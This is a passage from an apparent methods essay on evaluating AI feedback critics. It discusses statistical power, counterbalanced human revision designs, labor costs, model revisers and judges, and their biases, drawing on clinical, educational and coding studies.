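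Some benefits also fall outside a 14-day window. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer describes a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking the baby's heart because of a fast heart rate, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If the clinician had missed the defect, the baby might still have seemed fine two weeks later. The left-in-red rate would not have counted this success either, because the alert was yellow.

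The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some control clinicians had probably just used the tool for eleven weeks and may have kept the habits they learned. The trial also added no new incentives to follow the advice.

These are good reasons to expect the trial to miss a modest benefit, but they aren't evidence that the benefit exists. The adjusted interval narrowly excludes a halving of the odds of treatment failure, so a very large benefit is unlikely. A small benefit is plausible and would be worth having. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, so if it prevented 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, each would cost about $16 in model fees to prevent.

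Patient outcomes are too far removed from the critique to rank critics well. If a better critic prevented twice as many errors, the same reasoning would predict about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which is probably still too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect.

Researchers could improve their chances of detecting an effect on patient outcomes by concentrating on the patients for whom a critique is most likely to matter. In the 2025 study, the tool reduced treatment errors by 18% in visits where the model raised a red alert about treatment, compared with 13% overall. But selecting patients by their alerts could bias the comparison. Clinicians with the tool learn to avoid red alerts, so the visits that still trigger them may be harder than the red-alert visits in the control group. It would be safer to select patients by what is known before the clinician starts writing,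 such as age, temperature and heart rate.

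## The noise and cost of human revisers, and cheaper substitutes

A score for revised work reflects a critique more directly than a patient's recovery does, but a strong draft, a skilled reviser or a lenient rater can each raise the score by more than a better critic would.

### Four sources of variation

Suppose one person revises one draft and one rater scores the result. A simple model of the score is

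score = average + effect of the critique + draft + reviser + rater + leftover error

The draft, reviser and rater terms are positive for a good draft, a skilled reviser or a lenient rater, and negative for the opposite. The leftover error covers everything else, such as a bad day or a reviser who knows the draft's topic. If these terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the score, so each term accounts for a percentage of that variance.

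Random assignment keeps this variation from favoring one critic on average, but it doesn't remove any of it. The only remedy for two separate groups is a large sample:

revisions per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations of the score. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The formula gives 63 revisions per group when d is 0.5 and 393 when d is 0.2.

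The smaller difference is more realistic, since the effect was 0.19 in the German trial of GPT-3.5's feedback on essays. Two good critics probably differ from each other by less than either differs from no critique, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,570 revisions per group. Tufano's experiment had 24 reviews per condition, which by this formula is enough to detect only differences of about 0.8 or more.

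Uptake is much easier to compare. Referees at the ICLR conference updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those that didn't, so about 75 reviews per group would have been enough to detect the difference.

### Cancelling the draft and the reviser

Researchers need fewer revisions if they compare scores in pairs that have something in common:

pairs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r) / d²

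Here r is the correlation between the two scores in a pair. If r is 0.7, detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 118 pairs, or 236 revisions instead of 786.

The value of r depends on what the pair has in common. In the table, I assume that drafts account for 40% of the variance, revisers for 20%, raters for 10% and leftover error for 30%. These percentages are invented. The last column allows 50 minutes per revision.

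| The two scores come from | What cancels | r | Revisions needed for d = 0.2 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Nothing | 0 | 786 | 655 |
| The same reviser, different drafts | Reviser | 0.2 | 628 | 523 |
| The same draft, different revisers | Draft | 0.4 | 472 | 393 |
| The same draft and reviser | Draft and reviser | 0.6 | 314 | 262 |
| The same draft, reviser and rater | Draft, reviser and rater | 0.7 | 236 | 197 |

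Human revisers can't provide the last two rows, because on a second attempt they would remember the first critique and their own repairs.

A counterbalanced design avoids most of this. One person revises draft A with the critique and draft B without it, and another person does the reverse. Averaging over the four revisions cancels the differences between drafts and between people. If the same rater scores all four, only residual error remains. With the shares above, 59 such sets are enough, which is again 236 revisions.

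This design works only if the critique of one draft doesn't affect work on the other. Someone who learns from the critique of draft A may apply the lesson to draft B, which would raise the no-critique score and hide part of the benefit. Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from their alerts in this way. Half the revisers should therefore start with the draft that has no critique, so that researchers can check whether the order matters.

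Researchers can also score the original drafts and adjust for those scores statistically. If the first scores captured all of the variance due to drafts, which is 40% of the total, two separate groups would need 236 revisions each instead of 393. The adjustment requires only extra rating time and can't cause learning between drafts. The reduction is smaller in practice because the first scores are noisy too.

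### Many drafts from few people

The figures for separate groups assume that the revisions are independent. They aren't if each person works with only one critic and revises many drafts, since all of those revisions reflect the same person's skill and habits. The number of revisions needed is then larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of drafts per reviser and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variance due to differences between revisers. With 25 drafts per reviser and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 2.2. A difference of 0.2 then takes about 865 revisions per group, or 35 revisers. If revisers account for 20% of the variance, as in the invented example, the factor is 5.8.

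Adding drafts can't make up for having too few revisers. At an ICC of 0.05, 20 revisers per group would each have to revise almost a thousand drafts, and with 19, no number of drafts would be enough.

Revisers can differ a lot. In Google's translation experiment, one translator kept 79% of the false error marks, far more than the average. If that translator worked with only one of two critics being compared, the difference between the critics' results could come largely from the translator.

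### What the labor costs

The contractors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* took a median of about 50 minutes to critique a piece of code. As an illustration, if each revision took as long, 786 revisions would take about 655 hours, not counting the time to rate them. Schoolchildren who get ten minutes to revise an essay would need 131 hours for the same number of revisions. The 655-hour estimate uses the median, but the actual total depends on the mean, which is usually higher because a few tasks take very long.

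At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, the revisers' 655 hours cost $26,200. Thakkar and colleagues report that the ICLR feedback cost around 50 cents and took about a minute per review. At that price, critiques for a group of 393 would cost about $200, less than 1% of the revisers' cost.

ICLR didn't have to pay for the revisions, because the referees were writing reviews anyway. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* similarly used an existing economics course, with 354 students and 1,366 graded essays. Experiments cost much less where people already revise as part of their work, but researchers there have less control over revisers' effort and can't always withhold feedback.

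Rating adds to the cost, and raters disagree. In Saunders and colleagues' summarization work, labelers agreed only about 75% of the time, both when comparing two answers and when comparing two critiques, while guessing would give about 50%. The physicians who rated Penda's records agreed little better than chance on whether a record contained an error.

Paying for a second rating can save money overall. Suppose a critique raises true quality by 0.2 standard deviations, but half the variance in a single rating comes from the rater's inconsistency. The experiment then needs 785 revisions per group with one rating each, or 589 with two ratings averaged. If a revision takes 50 minutes and a rating takes ten, the second rating cuts total labor from 1,570 hours to 1,374. A third rating would raise the total slightly, to 1,397.

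Because of these costs, even well-funded developers turn to indirect measures. Ideally, OpenAI would have tested CriticGPT by training some coding models on ratings from contractors who had the critic's help and others on ratings from contractors who didn't, then comparing the code the models wrote. The researchers considered this too expensive and instead assumed that contractors who catch more bugs produce better training data. They warned, however, that critics might also introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

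### Comparing critics months apart

When a company compares a new version of its critic with one tested months earlier, the revisers may have changed in the meantime. If their unaided work improves by 0.05 standard deviations a month, a critic tested in May will appear 0.2 standard deviations better than an equally good one tested in January, which is as large as the difference the experiment was designed to detect.

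People improve with practice, as Jain's fact-checkers did, and get worse as they tire, especially late in a long session. The group's average skill also changes whenever people join or leave.

The best protection is to test both critics at the same time and assign them at random. If a company can't do that, it can include a no-critique group in every round and subtract its score. This removes the effect of general changes in skill, but not of changes in how much people benefit from a critique. Jain's fact-checkers gained less from the AI's evidence as they improved, so a new critic tested on experienced revisers could look worse than an older one tested on beginners. Rerunning the old critic with the current revisers would reveal this.

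Raters' standards can drift too. OpenAI collected its critique ratings over several months and showed contractors four critiques of the same code at once, because people rate more consistently within a comparison than across separate tasks. Raters can also compare revisions from different months side by side, as long as they don't know which month each came from.

### Models that revise the same draft twice

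Unlike a person, a language model can revise the same draft with and without a critique, with no memory of the other attempt. Comparing the two revisions therefore cancels out the effects of the draft and the reviser, as in the bottom rows of the table.

Saunders and colleagues did this with summaries, comparing the results of two methods. In "direct refinement", the model received a summary and wrote a better one. In "conditional refinement", it also received a critique.

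The comparison is fair only if both sides have the same resources. Conditional refinement appeared to beat direct refinement only when it used the best of several critiques, which take extra computation to write. When the model instead wrote eight direct refinements and kept the one it considered least open to criticism, the result was at least competitive with conditional refinement and possibly better. The results were noisy, and smaller models improved little or not at all by either method. For human revisers the equivalent resource is time, so a no-feedback group should have as much time to revise as the other group spends reading the critique and revising.

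Models also make placebo tests easy. Kim and colleagues gave their reviser a fixed critique that asked for general improvements in qualities like clarity and relevance. Its scores rose by 1.01 points, compared with 0.97 with no critique and 2.78 with matched critiques, so a general request to do better can't explain the gain from matched critiques.

### The critic's score depends on the reviser

Kim and colleagues also varied the sizes of the critic and the reviser separately on 1,000 writing tasks. The table gives the range of average changes on a ten-point scale.

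| Change | Quality of the critique, judged alone | How closely the revision followed the critique | Before-and-after gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same reviser (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser, same critique (4 comparisons) | No change | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

A model judge rated larger critics' critiques as better, but these added little to the average gain. Larger revisers gained considerably more from the same critiques. A critic's before-and-after score can therefore depend more on the reviser than on the critic.

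Larger revisers would probably have improved the drafts more than smaller ones even without critiques, and this analysis included no run of the larger revisers without critiques. It therefore doesn't establish that strong revisers benefit more from critiques.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) include that control in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted an error in each of 2,000 answers, mostly to programming, mathematics and logic questions. Two models then revised every answer, once with a short comment on how to fix the error and once without it.

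| Reviser | Errors fixed without the comment | Errors fixed with the comment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 86% | 96% | 9 points |
| Smaller model | 49% | 81% | 32 points |

The stronger reviser did better work but gained less from the comments, since it had only 14 points left to gain. If a company tests critics using a very strong model as the reviser, good and mediocre critics may look nearly the same because the model finds most faults by itself. The difference in usefulness might be much larger for the people who will use the critics.

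A weak reviser can also hide differences between critics because it may be unable to carry out good advice. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models had ten chances to correct their answers using feedback. On hard competition mathematics, even the best stayed 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using the feedback fully. Newer models would probably come closer, but they could have the same problem on tasks that are hard for them.

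Critics can also become specialized to one reviser. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting model, each to help a different reviser, and used their critiques to train one 8-billion-parameter model. That model gained 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, 2.75 with a critic trained for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 2.29 with one trained for a 3-billion-parameter model from another family. The critics trained for other models still provided most of the benefit, but all the revisers were language models. A critic trained to help a model may lose more of its benefit when the reviser is a person.

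### Do model revisers behave like people?

Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) made the most direct check in *Closing the Loop*. They used data from an economics course in which students wrote a persuasive letter, received reviews from three classmates, and revised it. They trained two models on these revisions to imitate the students, then compared the models' revisions with those of real students.

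One person coded the changes for ten essays. The real students made an average of 4.5 changes that followed the feedback and 1.4 that went beyond it. The models made between 1.1 and 3.6 changes that followed it and between 0.5 and 4.1 that went beyond it, depending on the model and how much randomness the researchers allowed in its output. In a larger comparison, GPT-4 also scored the students' revised essays higher than the models'.

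The comparison isn't exact, because the students read three separate reviews while the models received a merged version. GPT-4 is also a rough judge here. Its mean squared error against the instructors' scores was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, which amounts to a typical error of about 0.29, though Nair and colleagues call this reliable.

These were models from 2024, and the mismatch may have reversed since then. Don-Yehiya's larger reviser fixed 96% of planted errors when told how, whereas Wu and Schunn's students implemented 61% of their classmates' comments. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive and too sophisticated in their language. If a reviser tries every comment, a critic would gain by sending thirty, though a person might stop reading after five. *StudentSim* leaves to future work a direct comparison with real students given the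 same guidance.

Models are also poor at predicting which critiques people will like. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, asked six models to predict how 321 Japanese high-school students had rated feedback on biology questions. Without information about the students, the models' average ratings for each type of feedback had a rank correlation of 0.06 to 0.64 with the students' averages. Predictions for individual students were worse, with correlations often around 0.1 and at most 0.48 when the model was given six other ratings by the same student. The models overrated very detailed feedback and feedback full of symbols.

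This is indirect evidence about revision, because a reader can rate feedback highly without using it well. But a model that overrates detailed feedback may also handle it better than a student would when revising.

*ARIES* (2023), which compares scientists' edits after peer review with GPT-4's, notes that some edits need information a model doesn't have, such as the results of new experiments. A referee's most valuable comment may be a request for a missing control condition. The author can run the experiment, but a model with only the manuscript can add a caveat or invent a result. Using such a model to test critics would favor comments about wording and presentation over requests for new work.

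Revisions by a weak model can still be used to distinguish very good critiques from very bad ones. In *FeedEval* (2026), a model with only 1.5 billion parameters revised 300 essays using high- or low-quality feedback, and education experts preferred the revision based on the better feedback 70% of the time. But the two types of feedback differed greatly, with average usefulness ratings of 4.67 and 1.30 out of 5. If a gap that large produces only a 70% preference, this model's revisions would probably be a poor way to compare two decent critics.

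### The best repairs and the worst lessons

The best critic for revising a draft may not be the best one for teaching the writer. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, compared four sources of critiques on 200 websites written by two coding models:

- an AI agent that read the code
- an AI agent that tried to use the website
- written comments from people who had used it
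- problems that a model identified in recordings of those people using it

The same model revised the websites in every condition. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each coding model for each source of critiques, using revised versions of that model's own work, and had the trained copies write new websites.

The table shows how many tasks an AI agent could complete on the websites.

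| Source of critiques | Model 1: revised websites | Model 1: new websites after training | Model 2: revised websites | Model 2: new websites after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original website or untrained model) | 81% | 78.8% | 94% | 83.7% |
| Agent that read the code | 86% | 71.7% | 97% | 83.2% |
| Agent that used the website | 86% | 82.6% | 95% | 89.7% |
| Written comments from people | 83% | 75.5% | 93% | 86.4% |
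| Recordings of people | 85% | 84.8% | 94% | 90.8% |

Critiques based on the code were the best source for direct revision, tied in one case, but the worst for training. Six people who compared the new websites also gave the lowest ratings to models trained with these critiques and the highest to models trained with the recordings.

The evidence for the reversal is only suggestive. The first-place results for direct revision depend on one to three tasks out of 100, and the margins of error for the human ratings overlap. The 184 tasks for the new websites covered only 14 sites, so the clustering problem applies here too. The agent that read the code also produced about 15 critiques per website, compared with two to four from the other sources, so the number of critiques may matter as much as their source. Nobody revised the websites without a critique, so the gains in the revision columns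 only compare the websites before and after revision.

Still, quality gain needs a time frame. A critic that lists every fault may produce the best next draft, while one that shows a few problems in context may improve the drafts after that more. A company that wants people to learn from its critic should also score the first drafts they write later.

### Model judges can prefer the wrong revision

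Having a model revise saves little if people still have to rate thousands of results, so most of these experiments also use a model as the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that using a model as the judge can fail badly.

At first, their judge compared original answers with versions that contained a planted error but were otherwise almost identical. It chose the original at least 97% of the time.

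Its performance was much worse after revision. The larger reviser fixed more errors with the user's comment than without it, yet the judge more often preferred the revision made without the comment. It chose that revision in 38% of cases and the one made with the comment in 27%, and called the rest ties.

Some of those preferences could be reasonable, because both revisions had often fixed the error and the one without the comment might have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision with the comment had fixed the error and the other had not. The judge should have preferred the corrected revision every time, but it did so in 55% of cases for the larger reviser and 81% for the smaller one.

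A preference for style seems to be part of the explanation. Revisions made without the critique contained more changes to tone, length and formatting, while those made with it contained more changes to facts, logic and completeness. A revision that corrects one wrong number in response to a critique can lose to a general polish that leaves the number wrong.

Shared blind spots may also contribute. When the larger reviser judged the smaller one's work, it chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error without help, and in 72% of cases where it had needed the comment. A judge of similar ability to the reviser will therefore tend to miss the benefit in the cases where the critique was most needed.

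The researchers repeated the test with comments from real users, and the judge preferred the repaired answer in only 34% of cases for the larger reviser and 54% for the smaller. Those figures are less trustworthy because a model also decided which answers were repaired, and on this data its decisions agreed poorly with a human check (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct choices.

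A model can often detect whether a revision fixed a particular known fault, even when it can't reliably identify the better of two long texts. Planted faults therefore make both model and human judges more useful. This is only a partial solution, because checking for the known fault can miss new ones elsewhere. Even the human annotators said they couldn't guarantee that the revisions had introduced no new errors.

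People can't always replace the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the revisions but found it prohibitively difficult because the answers were long and covered too many specialized subjects.

Agreement between two model judges offers limited reassurance, because both could be biased toward polished writing. Kim and colleagues had a model from another company rescore 800 revisions, and the two judges agreed on 78% of the pairs that neither had scored as a tie. This shows that the scores don't depend entirely on one model. Their small human check is stronger evidence. Annotators compared answers from a model trained with the new critic's help with answers from a model trained with a much larger standard critic's help. They preferred the new critic's model on 35 of 49 prompts and the other model on 7.

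### Combining logs, models and people

Uptake logs cost almost nothing once a system is running, so they suit daily monitoring. Model revisers can screen many critics, and human revisers can then check whether the selected critics help people.

Model revisions are cheap enough for broad screening. Don-Yehiya's main experiments involved about 12,000 revisions, and the whole study cost about $2,000 in model fees, plus the computing time for the smaller model. At $40 an hour and 50 minutes per revision, $2,000 would buy 60 human revisions.

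Suppose a company has ten candidate critics. It could have a model revise each of 1,000 drafts eleven times, once with each critic's critique and once without any, for a total of 11,000 revisions. Some drafts should contain planted faults, and the judge should come from a different model family than the reviser and the critics. It would also help to repeat the screening with a weaker reviser and drop any critic that does well with only one of the two revisers.

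The human experiment could then compare the winning critic, a critic that ranked much lower, and no critique. In a counterbalanced design, three people would each revise the same three drafts, with a different condition for each draft. Under the invented variance shares from earlier, 40 such sets would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 between any two conditions. That is 360 revisions, or 300 hours, not counting the time to rate them. The lower-ranked critic accounts for about 100 of those hours, but without it the company would learn only whether the winner helps, not whether the model revisers ranked the critics correctly.

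The company could also reduce the number of human revisions it needs by adjusting for the score that a model reviser got on the same draft under the same condition. The reduction is roughly the square of the correlation between the model and human scores, after accounting for the variation that the design already cancels. It would be about 23% at a correlation of 0.48, the highest that Furuhashi's models reached for individual students' ratings, and 1% at a correlation of 0.1. For now, model revisers are probably more useful for deciding which critics to test on people than for making that test smaller.

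If the human results match the model ranking, the company can screen the next few versions with models alone. It should repeat the human check when it changes the reviser model, the judge or the type of work, or when the critic's users have gained a lot of experience. The logs can also help it decide when to repeat the check. If developers suddenly stop acting on security warnings, for example, somebody should read a sample of those warnings and find out whether the critic or its users have changed.
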